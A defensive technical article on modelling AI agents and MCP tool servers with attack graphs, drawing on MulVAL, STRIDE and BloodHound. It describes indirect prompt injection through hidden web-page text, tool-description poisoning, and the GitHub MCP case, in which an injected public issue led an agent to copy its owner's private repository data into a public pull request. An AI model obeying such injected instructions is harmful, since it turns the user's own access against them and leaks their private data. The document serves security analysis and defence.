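# Attack graphs for AI agents and their tools: modelling trust between agents, servers and data sources

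## Agents, tool servers and trust boundaries

An attack graph is a diagram of how an intruder can chain small weaknesses into a serious breach. Security researchers first drew these graphs for computer networks and now also draw them for AI agents. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools, which are functions that do things like read a file or send an email. The model only produces text, and the software around it turns some of that text into actions. An attack graph of an agent therefore has to show whose text can influence which actions.

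Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The protocol's maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits when they announced the current version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Many of these downloads are automated, so the figure is a poor guide to the number of users, but the standard is clearly in wide use.

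In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the host is the program, such as a chat application or code editor, that runs the model and connects it to tool servers. A tool server is a program that offers tools or data to agents. The host contains clients, small connectors that each communicate with exactly one server. The servers draw on data sources such as a folder on a laptop, a company database or the public web. MCP's *Architecture* (2026) gives most of the security work to the host, which controls which connections exist, handles the user's consent, and combines the material that arrives through the different clients. A server should receive only the information it needs, and it should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers.

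That last rule keeps the servers apart, but their text still mixes once it reaches the host. The host gathers everything into one context, the running text from which the model produces its next output, and the model can then copy text from one server into a call to another.

### One request, from listing to result

Suppose that an employee asks an assistant to summarise a supplier's web page. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the exchange runs like this:

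1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server returns its tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments that the tool accepts. The host puts these into the model's context with the employee's request.
2. The model picks a tool and writes out the arguments, in this case the address of the page. The maintainers call tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them without a person selecting each one.
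3. The client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and the arguments. The server runs the function and fetches the page.
4. The server returns the text of the page. The client passes it to the model, which either answers the employee or picks another tool.

Whatever the server returns, including error messages, becomes part of the context the model uses to make its next choice. When a call fails because, for example, a date is in the wrong format, clients should pass the error on so that the model can correct itself and try again. A server can also request more information before completing a call, and the client then repeats the call with the answers attached. A map that records only successful results will therefore miss some of the channels through which a server's text can influence the agent.

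A lesser problem in drawing an attack graph is that two servers may each offer a tool with the same name, such as `search`. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that clients add a prefix to tell the tools apart, but warns against using the server's self-reported name as that prefix because it is not guaranteed to be unique.

### The office assistant and its boundaries

The running example is an office assistant with three tools. The assistant runs in a host on an employee's laptop, and each tool has its own server. The web-fetch tool retrieves the page at a given address. The file-reading tool opens documents in a folder that the employee shares with colleagues. The email tool sends messages from the employee's account. In this example, all three tools work exactly as their developers intended.

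Engineers look for weak points in such a system by threat modelling, which means drawing the system, asking what could go wrong at each part, and deciding how to respond. The drawing is usually a data-flow diagram, which shows the outside parties (the employee, the owners of websites, the recipients of email), the processes (the host and the servers), the data stores (the shared folder) and the flows of data between them. Engineers mark the trust boundaries on the diagram, which are the points where data, instructions or authority pass between parties that deserve different degrees of trust. Many then work through STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg drew up at Microsoft in 1999. Spoofing is posing as someone else, as when a rogue server takes the name of the company's email server. Tampering is unauthorised change, for example to a document in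 the shared folder. Repudiation is denying an action when nobody can prove who took it, for example whether the employee or the assistant sent an email. A salary list reaching a stranger would be information disclosure, and a page so long that the assistant stalls on it would be denial of service. Elevation of privilege is gaining powers one was never given, for example when whoever wrote a web page gains the use of the employee's email account. STRIDE identifies these threats individually, and an attack graph can then show how they connect.

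The assistant has seven boundaries worth marking.

| Boundary | What crosses | Who controls it | What authority follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee to host | Requests and approvals | The employee | The assistant may use its tools on the employee's behalf |
| Tool server to host, at listing | Names, descriptions and schemas | Whoever writes or runs the server | The text can influence every later choice of tool |
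| Model to host | A proposed call with its arguments | The model, and indirectly anyone whose text is in its context | The host makes the call unless a rule or the employee stops it |
| Host to tool server | Arguments and credentials | The host | The server acts with the employee's access |
| Web to fetch server, then to the model | The text of a page | Anyone who can publish or edit the page | Officially none; in practice, influence over the next call |
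| Shared folder to file server, then to the model | Documents, some of them confidential | Colleagues, and outsiders whose documents they have saved there | The model can repeat the contents in later calls |
| Email server to the outside world | Messages and attachments | The model, which writes the text and picks the recipient | The message goes out in the employee's name, and usually for good |

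Two of these boundaries are weaker than they look. The web-fetch tool can send data out as well as bring text in, because the address it requests reaches the site's owner and can contain data. Removing the email tool would therefore not stop a leak. The shared folder is also a weak boundary if the file server runs on the laptop. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that local servers run with the same privileges as the client. The file server's own code may keep it to one folder, but the operating system would let it read much more. A host can enforce a stricter limit with a sandbox, a restricted environment that controls which files and network addresses the server can reach.

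None of the three tools is alarming on its own. A March 2026 post on the protocol's official blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) explained that the risk comes from combining tools and cannot be judged from any single server, because users routinely mix tools from several servers in one session. The post quoted a reader of the programmer Simon Willison's newsletter, who wanted labels showing whether a tool reads private data, takes in untrusted content or can send data out. Once untrusted text had entered a run, the software would refuse to let all three properties combine, as they do in the office assistant.

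### When data carries instructions

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, and the model follows them. In the office example, the attack could begin with the supplier's web page. Someone who can edit the page adds a passage, perhaps in a colour that human readers cannot see, telling AI assistants to open a certain file and send it to a certain address. When the employee asks for a summary, the fetch tool returns the page with the hidden passage. If the model complies, it calls the file-reading tool and then the email tool. Each server receives a well-formed request with valid credentials and carries it out, so the attacker does not need to break into any of these systems or have an account on them.

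Tool poisoning places malicious instructions in a tool's description, so they arrive when the host lists the tools, before the employee has asked for anything. The model reads all the descriptions together to choose a tool, so a poisoned description on the web-fetch server could change how the model uses the email tool, even if the model never calls the poisoned tool. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, clients must treat a tool's annotations (optional notes about how the tool behaves) as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This rule is useful for software that might, for instance, skip a confirmation because an annotation marks a tool as harmless. It helps less with descriptions, because a model has to read what a tool is for before choosing it. Inspecting the descriptions on the first day is not enough either, because a server can change them after the user has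 approved them.

Both attacks make the agent a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority on someone else's behalf. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a compiler on a commercial time-sharing system. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. It also let users name a file for their debugging output. One user named the system's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records. The compiler had both its own authority and the user's, but no way to specify which to use for a given file.

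The MCP documents use the term "confused deputy" more narrowly. Some MCP servers are proxies that forward requests to another company's service, and they may identify themselves to that service with one fixed ID, whoever made the request. After a user has approved the proxy once, the service may leave a cookie in the user's browser that skips the consent screen next time. An attacker can then register a client with the proxy and send the user a link. When the user clicks it, the service skips the consent screen because of the cookie, and the proxy sends an authorization code to an address the attacker chose. The attacker exchanges the code for access in the user's name. The MCP guidance requires the proxy to obtain the user's consent for each client separately before it forwards anything to the other company.

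A programmer can write that check because the proxy can look up which client made the request. The office assistant has nothing comparable to look up, because a call to the email tool has the same format and credentials whether the employee's wishes or a stranger's web page led to it.

Ordinary software avoids this trouble by keeping instructions and data in separate channels. A shop's website that looks up a customer can send the database a fixed query and, separately, the customer's name, which the database treats as a string of characters whatever it contains. An operating system applies the same rule every time it checks whether a program may open a file. A language model, however, receives the developer's instructions, the employee's request, the tool descriptions and the fetched page as one sequence of text. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the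 employee's words more weight than the contents of a web page. This training stops many attacks, but it sometimes fails, and an attacker who fails with one wording can try another.

MCP's checks on tool results do not restore the separation. If a server publishes a schema for its output, its results must conform to it and clients should verify that they do. In the specification's own example, a weather tool returns a temperature, a humidity and a text field for conditions. A program can confirm that the temperature is a number, but the text field accepts any string, including an instruction to the model. Schemas are still useful because an attacker can do little with a numeric field, but a tool that fetches web pages has to return free text.

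### What MCP enforces since July 2026

The maintainers released the current version of MCP on 28 July 2026. In such specifications, MUST in capitals marks a requirement, and SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason. Even a MUST is not enforced until somebody checks compliance, so it matters which party can do that for the office assistant.

Programs are best at checking the rules on access tokens. A token is a digital pass that an authorization server issues to a client. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server to reject any token that was not issued specifically for it, and forbids it to pass a client's token on to another service. If a thief steals the employee's token for the file server, an email server that follows the rule will refuse it. The July version adds protection against a related attack,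 in which a rogue authorization server gets a client to hand over a code that a legitimate one has issued. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires clients to compare the issuer named in a response with the one on record before they redeem the code, but only recommends that authorization servers name themselves. The same revision deprecates the registration method that the attack on proxies exploits, though the method will keep working for some time to support older systems.

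All of this applies only where a server uses authorization. The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol specification made authorization optional, and WorkOS (2026), a company that sells authentication software, still describes it as optional under the July version. Token rules also do not prevent the attack through the supplier's page, because the host holds a valid token for every server and uses each one as intended.

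The largest change in July removed sessions from MCP, so each request now carries everything the server needs to interpret it. The list of tools a server returns may still change over time and depend on the caller's permissions, but it may no longer vary between connections. Two clients with the same permissions should therefore get the same list at any given moment, which should make a server's tools easier to map. Requests sent over the web must also name the tool in a header, so a company can block a particular tool at its network gateway without reading the message body.

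Servers that need to keep state between calls now give the model an identifier, such as a shopping basket number, which the model includes in later calls. The identifier therefore sits in the model's context, where other text can influence what happens to it. Servers that use authorization must not treat possession of the identifier as proof of identity.

Another July rule lets a server ask the user a question only while it is handling a request from the client. The maintainers' post on the release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026) explains that every such prompt now traces back to something that the user "or their agent" started. A prompt therefore satisfies the rule even if a web page led the agent to start the call.

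The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification mostly makes recommendations for the boundary between the model and its tools. A human should always be able to refuse a call. Clients should ask for confirmation before sensitive operations, show the user the arguments before sending them, check results before the model sees them, and keep logs. Servers must "sanitize tool outputs", but the MCP page gives no method for doing so, and a malicious server would ignore the requirement anyway. The overview in the June draft of the July version states that hosts "must" obtain consent before invoking any tool, but this "must" is in lower case, and under the document's own rule such words have their defined force only in capitals. The same overview states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", as did the November 2025 overview.

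The concession is fair, because a protocol governs the messages between programs, and no message can prove that an employee read a confirmation box before clicking on it. Still, the official guidance is lopsided. *Security Best Practices* covers tokens, cookies and redirects in great detail but has no section on prompt injection or tool poisoning, and the July announcement does not mention prompt injection. A proposal for standard labels on trust and sensitivity, close to what Willison's reader had in mind, was still a draft at Model Context Protocol in the spring of 2026, and the July list of changes does not include it. For now, each host's developers must work out for themselves which tools read private data, which bring in text from strangers, and which can send data out.

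## MulVAL: how a network attack graph is built

Network administrators had the same difficulty with machines long before it arose with tools. A vulnerability scanner, which checks computers for known flaws, lists each machine's flaws separately. It does not show that a flaw on a public web server matters because that server can reach a file server that supplies programs to everybody's workstation. Attack graphs began as a way to trace these connections, at first on paper and later by program. Most later work builds on the program MulVAL (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005).

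### From attack trees to graphs of states

The paper version of an attack graph is the attack tree, which *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) popularised. The attacker's goal sits at the top, and the ways of reaching it branch out below. In Schneier's example, a thief who wants to open a safe can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily. The goal is an OR node because any one of these is enough. Overhearing the combination is an AND node because it needs all of its branches. The thief has to listen in on the owner and also get the owner to say the numbers aloud.

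Costs can then be calculated from the bottom of the tree up. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches. In Schneier's illustration, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe. If the owner raises the pay of the person who knows the combination, so that the bribe costs $80,000, the cheapest attack rises only to $60,000, because the thief switches to threats. An owner who looked only at the bribery branch would greatly overestimate how much the pay rise improved security.

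Schneier's method for drawing an attack tree is to think of every attack on the goal, then give the tree to someone else to extend, possibly over several months. That is reasonable for a safe, but a network may change several times before the tree is finished.

In 2002 Oleg Sheyner and colleagues automated the drawing of attack graphs, in a paper that Longstaff and Wing (2004) reprinted in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*. They used a model checker, a program that searches the states a system can reach for one that breaks a stated rule. A model checker normally stops after reporting one violation, but Sheyner's group modified one to keep every route to a violation. Each node in the resulting graph is a state of the whole network, including which services are running, which machines trust each other and what the attacker controls. Each edge is one attack step that changes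 one state into another.

The test network had two machines behind a firewall and an intrusion detector monitoring traffic from outside. The attacker could use four kinds of attack step and wanted root, the administrator account with full control, on the machine with the database. One path that avoided detection went through the other machine. The attacker exploited a flaw in that machine's login service, used the machine to plant a file that made the database machine trust it, logged in to the database machine from there, and then exploited a local flaw to become root.

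### Why snapshots multiply

Sheyner and colleagues needed 91 yes-or-no values to describe that small network. Only 101 of the 2⁹¹ possible combinations were reachable, and the tool finished in about five seconds. They then added two machines, four kinds of attack step and several new flaws. The description grew to 229 values, and the graph grew to 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges and took two hours to build. Model checking took only five minutes of that, so better graph-building code would have helped a lot, but the number of snapshots would still have grown.

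Suppose an attacker can break into any of ten workstations, in any order, and no break-in affects another. A graph of snapshots has a node for every possible set of compromised workstations, which makes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, nodes. It also contains 10!, or 3,628,800, paths from "none" to "all ten", which differ only in the order of the steps. A graph with one node for each condition ("the attacker controls workstation 4") holds the same information in ten nodes. Adding an eleventh workstation doubles the number of snapshots but adds only one condition.

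Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik proposed this change in 2002, in *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis*. They treated each flaw, connection and privilege as a separate attribute, and each attack step as requiring certain attributes and establishing others. They needed at most 229 nodes for Sheyner's enlarged network, one for each value in the description, and could still generate the full attack tree from them.

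### Monotonicity

The smaller graph depends on an assumption that Ammann and colleagues call monotonicity, which is that nothing an attacker does removes a condition that another attack step needs. The attacker never loses a capability or has to backtrack, so the graph doesn't need to record the order of the steps. The assumption also rules out negated preconditions, so an attack step can require that a service is running but not that it is switched off.

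A program starts with the attributes that hold initially, applies every attack step whose preconditions are met, adds the results to the list, and repeats until a round produces nothing new. With |A| attributes, at most |A| rounds can add anything. With |E| attack steps, each round takes at most about |A| × |E| operations, so the total is of the order of |A|² × |E|. This total is polynomial, whereas the number of snapshots is exponential in the number of attributes.

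Some real attacks break the assumption. An attacker who forwards traffic through another machine uses up a port there, and another known attack patches the flaw it exploits, which shuts other attackers out. Ammann and colleagues argue that neither exception matters much, because the attacker can switch one port between uses, and the patch does not hinder the attacker's own later steps. Their laboratory had spent more than a year encoding attacks from training sessions for penetration testers (people whom companies hire to attack their systems), and had not yet found one that fitted the assumption worse than these two. The attack on the login service in Sheyner's example also breaks the assumption, because it crashes the service, but an attacker who has gained root can usually restart it. Ammann and colleagues leave out the attacker who gets caught and loses everything, which is a larger omission.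 Still, the error is safer for a defender, because a graph that ignores such setbacks will include some attacks that would fail in practice but will not miss any because of them.

### Facts and rules in Datalog

MulVAL describes a network in Datalog, a small language for logical deduction. In its worked example, a web server is in an outer zone that the internet can reach, and a file server and a workstation are in an inner zone behind another firewall. The file server holds the web pages. It also holds the workstation's application programs, because the administrators want to install each program once instead of on every machine.

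A Datalog fact is a statement about particular things. Without the network protocol and the catalogue number of the flaw, four of the facts in the example look like this:

```
located(attacker, internet).
hacl(internet, webServer, 80).
networkService(webServer, httpd, 80, apache).
vulExists(webServer, httpd, remoteExploit, privEscalation).
```

The attacker is on the internet. The firewall lets traffic from the internet reach port 80 on the web server (`hacl` stands for "host access control list"). The program `httpd` listens on that port and runs under a limited account called `apache`. `httpd` has a flaw that someone on another machine can exploit to gain the program's privileges.

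An interaction rule gives the conditions under which an attacker gains something new. The rule for exploiting a flaw from a distance is, again slightly shortened:

```
execCode(Attacker, Host, User) :-
    netAccess(Attacker, Host, Port),
    networkService(Host, Program, Port, User),
    vulExists(Host, Program, remoteExploit, privEscalation).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", each comma means "and", and the full stop ends the rule. Capitalised words are variables that can stand for any machine, program or account, and lower-case words are fixed. The rule therefore means that an attacker can run code of their choice on a machine, with an account's privileges, if they can reach a port, a program listens on that port under that account, and the program has the right kind of flaw. `Program` appears in two of the conditions, so both must refer to the same program.

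Another rule lets an attacker use one machine as a stepping stone to the next:

```
netAccess(Attacker, Host2, Port) :-
    execCode(Attacker, Host1, User),
    hacl(Host1, Host2, Port).
```

Each rule's conclusion is a condition of the other, so the two rules can form chains of any length without a separate rule for chains.

The last step of the example uses a rule that involves no flaw at all:

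```
execCode(Attacker, Host, root) :-
    accessFile(Attacker, Host, write, Path).
```

Under one MulVAL rule, an attacker who can alter files on a machine can hide malicious code in a program and wait for somebody to run it. The rule is crude, since being able to alter a text file would not be enough, and it assumes that somebody will run the program.

The 2005 version of MulVAL had 24 rules in 393 lines of code. The rules describe general methods of attack, so a newly reported flaw requires a new fact but no change to the rules. Ou and colleagues took the facts about flaws from two public databases, one with tests for whether a machine has a given flaw and the other with the flaw's effects. MulVAL could handle 169 of the 202 Red Hat Linux flaws listed at the time (84%). It could not handle flaws that directly leak or alter data, because the database of effects did not record which data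 was affected. MulVAL could deduce that an attacker who controls a machine can read its files, but not that a flaw leaks a file by itself.

### The derivation and its graph

Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006), in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, made MulVAL record each use of a rule and built a graph from the record. They used the same three machines. In this version `httpd` has its flaw, and so does `mountd`, the file server's program for connecting other machines to shared folders. The administrators have also mistakenly let the web server write to the shared folder. The table uses the paper's numbering, which runs backwards from the goal.

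| Node | What the attacker gains | What makes it possible |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Access to port 80 on the web server | The attacker is on the internet, and the firewall allows the traffic |
| 5 | Control of the web server as `apache` | Node 6, and the flaw in `httpd` |
| 4 | Access to `mountd` on the file server | Node 5, and a firewall that lets the web server through |
| 3 | Control of the file server as root | Node 4, and the flaw in `mountd` |
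| 2 | Power to alter the shared folder | Either node 3, because root can write there, or node 5, because the web server can write there over the network |
| 1 | Power to alter programs on the workstation | Node 2, and the workstation's use of programs from the shared folder |
| 0 | Control of the workstation as root | Node 1, and the rule about altered programs |

Each numbered node is an OR node, since one derivation is enough to establish it. Each use of a rule is an AND node, since all its conditions must hold. There are eight uses of rules for the seven numbered nodes because node 2 has two derivations. The leaves are the facts about the configuration, such as firewall settings and flaws, and they are what an administrator can change. The result is close to one of Schneier's trees, except that node 5 appears only once even though both routes to node 2 share it.

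MulVAL's reasoning can be circular. For example, an attacker with root on a machine can alter its files, and can use that ability to gain root. MulVAL avoids repeating this loop forever by storing each conclusion and reusing it, but its record of the reasoning can still contain loops that don't help explain an attack. Ou, Boyer and McQueen described a way to find and remove these loops but had not yet implemented it.

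The method had already been useful in a 2005 test on a real network with about 700 users. The administrators supplied a short policy of who could read or change what, and MulVAL reported any access outside it. The scanner found four flaws on the workstations. Only one, in a library for reading images, gave an outsider a way in. The other three were in the core of the operating system and could be exploited only by someone who already had access to the machine. The administrators trusted everyone with an account, so they patched only the library and avoided rebooting machines that ran for months at a time. That decision depended on the trust being justified, because an attacker with a stolen password could have exploited the other three flaws.

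### What the computation costs

Ou and colleagues proved in 2006 that MulVAL needs on the order of N² deductions for a network of N machines. The stepping-stone rule requires the most deductions because it has variables for two machines, each of which could be any of the N. The other variables, such as ports and accounts, do not add further factors of N. The graph therefore has at most on the order of N² nodes and edges, and building it takes on the order of N² log N time, where the log N factor comes from looking up existing nodes.

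When every machine could reach every other, which is the worst case, MulVAL's measured running time grew somewhat faster than N² but slower than N³, up to N = 1,000 machines. Memory was the tighter limit, since the largest networks nearly filled the computer's one gigabyte. Sheyner's tool took about 15 minutes for 10 machines with five flaws each, and produced 10 million edges. Ou, Boyer and McQueen ran Sheyner's tool on a weaker computer, so the exact ratio of the times means little. However, the hardware does not affect whether running time grows exponentially, as it does for Sheyner's tool, or polynomially, as it does for MulVAL.

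A small attack graph can contain an enormous number of paths. If an attacker passes through twenty points in a row with two alternatives at each, a graph of perhaps a hundred nodes contains 2²⁰ paths, or just over a million. An older MulVAL feature that printed the paths separately became unmanageable on a real network of only 20 machines. The number of attack paths is a poor measure of risk because it depends so heavily on how often the routes branch and rejoin.

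Two decades later, computing time is a minor concern and supplying the facts and rules is the hard part. Stevanovic and Wachter (2026), in *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting*, converted the output of three modern scanners into MulVAL facts and used language models to help write new rules. They tested this on 54 web-security exercises. The median run took 24.9 seconds, of which MulVAL's reasoning took 2.7. All 54 exercises produced a graph with a path to the goal, but an attacker may not be able to use such a path. On average the graphs contained 53.7% of the kinds of flaw that each exercise required, and 83.9% of the paths were unrelated to those flaws.

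### Attaching probabilities

MulVAL's basic graph shows only what an attacker can and cannot reach. To rank the routes, analysts give each step a probability of success, assuming the attacker already meets its conditions. In an invented example, the attacker takes over the web server with probability 0.5. From there, the attack on `mountd` succeeds with probability 0.4, and writing to the shared folder over the network succeeds with probability 0.5. Somebody runs an altered program with probability 0.8.

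When several steps must all succeed, their combined probability is the product of their individual probabilities, so taking the web server and then the file server through `mountd` has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If either of two routes is enough, the attacker fails only if both fail, so routes with success probabilities p and q have a combined probability of 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). For an attacker already on the web server, the chance of altering the shared folder is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The whole attack then succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.28.

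Scoring each complete route first would give a different answer. The route through `mountd` scores 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16 and the other scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2, and the formula for alternatives combines them into about 0.33. This is too high because the formula treats the routes as independent when they share their first and last steps, so it counts one break-in at the web server as two separate chances.

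Even the 0.7 is correct only if the two ways of altering the folder are independent, meaning that failure at one doesn't change the chance of success at the other. If the same careless administrator left both open, they will tend to succeed together, and the combined chance could be as low as 0.5. If each tended to work where the other failed, it could be as high as 0.9. Multiplying along a route is correct as long as each number is the chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded. But analysts often take the numbers from a catalogue that rates each flaw separately, so they are assuming independence there too.

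The attacker may not get to try both routes. Sheyner's group studied an attacker who wanted to stay unnoticed, using arbitrarily chosen detection rates. The attack on the login service escaped notice 20% of the time, and the attacker could then work from inside, where nothing was monitored, so the chance of success was 0.2. A new sensor between the two machines reduced it to 0.025. The attacker's best route was now a different one, which was to plant the trust file from outside unnoticed (0.5) and then log in from outside unnoticed (0.05). Sheyner's group used the best single route instead of combining them, which makes sense for an attacker whose first mistake sets off the alarm. The formula for alternatives suits an attacker who can fail quietly and try again.

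### Choosing a cut

A cut is a set of nodes or edges whose removal breaks every path to the goal. A defender can stop an AND step by removing any one of its conditions, but has to remove every alternative to block an OR node. In the MulVAL example, patching `mountd` alone does not protect the workstation, because the attacker can still write to the shared folder from the web server. Making the folder read-only alone leaves the `mountd` route open. Doing both is a cut, but patching `httpd` is a smaller one, because both routes pass through the web server.

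A larger cut is sometimes better than the smallest one. In the 2005 version of the example, which had only the `mountd` route, Ou and colleagues moved the web pages onto the web server and blocked traffic from the outer zone to the inner one. MulVAL then found no violations, with both flaws still unpatched. These changes take more work than a patch, but patching `httpd` would protect the network only until someone found another flaw in it.

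Sheyner's group proved that finding the smallest cut is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly as the graphs grow. It is much easier to find a minimal cut, which stops working if any item is removed, although a smaller cut might exist elsewhere. The group's procedure blocks one kind of attack step at a time until the attacker can no longer reach the goal. If the steps have different costs to block, it starts with the cheapest. As described, the procedure can block something unnecessary, so a defender should finish by unblocking each item in turn to check whether the cut holds without it.

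On the test network, blocking any one of three kinds of attack step would have stopped the attacker. One was remote login between machines that trust each other, which ordinary users do all the time. A patch can't remove this step because the login is working as intended. An administrator can only withdraw the trust, and then users have to type their passwords again.

### Identity graphs

BloodHound, which Andy Robbins, Rohan Vazarkar and Will Schroeder released in 2016, draws graphs mostly of such legitimate steps. It maps Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing a company's accounts, groups and computers, which are the graph's nodes. The edges are relations between them, such as belonging to a group, having administrator rights on a computer, being able to reset someone's password, or having a user logged in.

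Suppose a trainee belongs to the help-desk group, which has administrator rights on a PC in a meeting room. The person who administers all the company's accounts gave a presentation on that PC and forgot to log out. An attacker who has taken over the trainee's account can use the help desk's rights to control the PC, extract the administrator's credentials from its memory, and take over every account in the company. This can work even if every machine on the path is fully patched.

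Defenders have to cut the path by changing permissions and habits. The company could remove the help desk's rights on that PC, or forbid its most powerful administrators to log in to ordinary machines. Defenders look for choke points, which are nodes or edges that many paths share, because one change there removes many paths. Many edges in such a graph need no other condition, so a shortest-path search can replace much of MulVAL's rule-based reasoning. The facts come mostly from the directory, and the analyst does not need a list of software flaws. But people log in and out all day, so a map made in the morning may be wrong by the afternoon.

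Identity graphs are the closer precedent for agents. The office assistant in the previous section has no flaw for a scanner to find, but a graph of permissions would show that it can read the shared folder and send messages outside the company. The graph would not show how someone who writes a web page could get the assistant to use those permissions. This step, an indirect prompt injection, may work on one attempt and fail on the next, whereas a person with the right to reset a password can use it whenever they like. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extended MulVAL with facts and rules for steps like prompt injection.

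### Five assumptions

Network attack graphs, including those with probabilities, rest on five assumptions that agents may break:

1. Known topology. The analyst knows every machine and which of them can reach which. MulVAL treats any connection missing from its facts as impossible, so an incomplete map makes a network look safer than it is.
2. Known flaws. Somebody has found each weakness and recorded its effect. MulVAL can relax this by inventing flaws and testing what would follow. On a simulated network of 1,000 machines and 20 programs, it took 12 seconds to test every possible single flaw and 273 seconds to test every pair.
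3. Fixed rules. The same conditions always give the attacker the same new capability, whatever the users happen to be doing at the time.
4. Monotonicity. The attacker keeps every capability once gained, and no step spoils the conditions for another.
5. Independent steps. Once its preconditions hold, the chance that a step succeeds does not depend on how the other steps turned out. Only graphs with probabilities need this assumption.

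## Two attacks through code-repository servers

In 2025 researchers worked out two attacks, both through tool servers for code repositories, that show how far the network method applies to agents. A repository is a folder of files together with a record of every change to them. Many programmers keep that record with a free program called Git, and GitHub is a website that hosts public and private repositories. One attack used GitHub's tool server as its developers had built it. The other relied on programming errors in a different server, which runs Git on the user's own computer.

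### From a public issue to a public pull request

Anyone on GitHub can open an issue (a bug report or comment) on an ordinary public repository. People propose changes to a repository's files by opening a pull request, which anyone can read if the repository is public. GitHub's tool server lets an agent read issues and open pull requests on its user's behalf in any repository the user's credential covers.

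Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner turned this arrangement against its user in a demonstration, which Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes. They set up a test account with one public repository, a simple Pacman game, and several private ones. They connected the account to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, running Claude 4 Opus, which was then a very recent model. The attack took five steps:

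1. An outsider opens an issue on the Pacman repository, with instructions for an agent in its text.
2. The owner asks the agent to look at the open issues.
3. The agent fetches the issues, and the outsider's text enters its context.
4. Following that text, the agent reads the owner's private repositories.
5. The agent opens a pull request on the Pacman repository that contains what it found.

The pull request revealed the names of private repositories, the owner's plan to move to South America, and the owner's salary. The issue's wording seemed harmless, with praise for the project, regret that the author was not better known, and a request for a chapter about the author based on all their repositories. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison called the combination of private data, malicious instructions and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". His reader later wanted labels for these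 same three properties.

Milanta and Beurer-Kellner did not need a bug in GitHub's server. The server could reach the private repositories because it works on the user's account, as heise online explained in *Attack via GitHub MCP server*. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server, because the agent made only calls that the owner had authorised.

Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so an attentive owner could have stopped the attack when the agent turned to a private repository. Many users choose "Always Allow" instead and stop watching. Invariant published the record of one successful run but no attack success rate (the share of trials in which an attack reaches its goal). The run shows that the path exists and that a fairly crude instruction can lead a carefully trained model along it, but an analyst cannot use one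 run to estimate the probability that the injection step succeeds.

### One credential, different levels of trust

The attack appears on a graph only if the analyst splits GitHub's server into separate nodes according to who can read and write each part. An analyst used to drawing networks might give the server a single node, because the agent's connection to it is authenticated, GitHub is a reputable company, and every call in the attack goes to the same server with the same credential. On that graph, data leaves GitHub, passes through the agent and returns to GitHub, which looks like ordinary traffic with a trusted partner.

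| Part of the account | Who can write there | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Issues on the public repository | Anyone on GitHub | Everybody |
| Private repositories | The owner and people the owner invites | The same people |
| Pull requests on the public repository | Anyone on GitHub, including the owner's agent | Everybody |

The outsider can write an issue but cannot read the private repositories. The agent has one credential that lets it read both, and it can copy private text to a place where the outsider can see it. MulVAL already makes a similar distinction for computers by recording both the machine and the account an attacker controls on it. Repositories with the same readers and writers can share a node, so a company with thousands of repositories would not need thousands of nodes.

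Splitting the node also shows where to cut the path. Invariant proposed a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. Before each call, a program compares the call's repository and owner with those in earlier calls, and blocks the call if they differ. An agent that has read the Pacman issues then can't open a private repository, but it also can't do legitimate work across two repositories, such as updating a program to match a change in a shared library. The rule covers only the GitHub tools on its list, so the agent could still read a private file on the owner's laptop through another server. An injected issue could also still lead the agent to damage the Pacman repository itself.

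The owner could instead issue a credential for the public repository alone. Invariant considers such credentials too rigid and recommends its own software for enforcing rules while the agent runs, a product it had an interest in promoting. For an owner who only wants help with bug reports, the narrow credential is the simpler way to block the attack. GitHub checks it on every request, regardless of what text the model has read.

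### Toxic flow analysis

Invariant called the attack a toxic agent flow, in which an indirect prompt injection triggers a harmful sequence of tool calls. Each call can be harmless and permitted on its own. In July 2025 Invariant Labs (2025), by then the research division of the security company Snyk, released a preview of a program that looks for such sequences before an attacker uses them.

Toxic flow analysis builds a flow graph of the orders in which an agent could call its connected tools. It labels the tools with properties such as how far to trust them, how sensitive their data is, and whether they could be used to send data out (an exfiltration sink). It then finds and scores the sequences that would break security. The analysis can use the tool lists alone or add records of what the agent did when it ran. *Securing the MCP Servers Ecosystem*, a guide from Snyk, summarises the pattern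 to look for as untrusted, then sensitive, then public. The office assistant's three tools can form this sequence.

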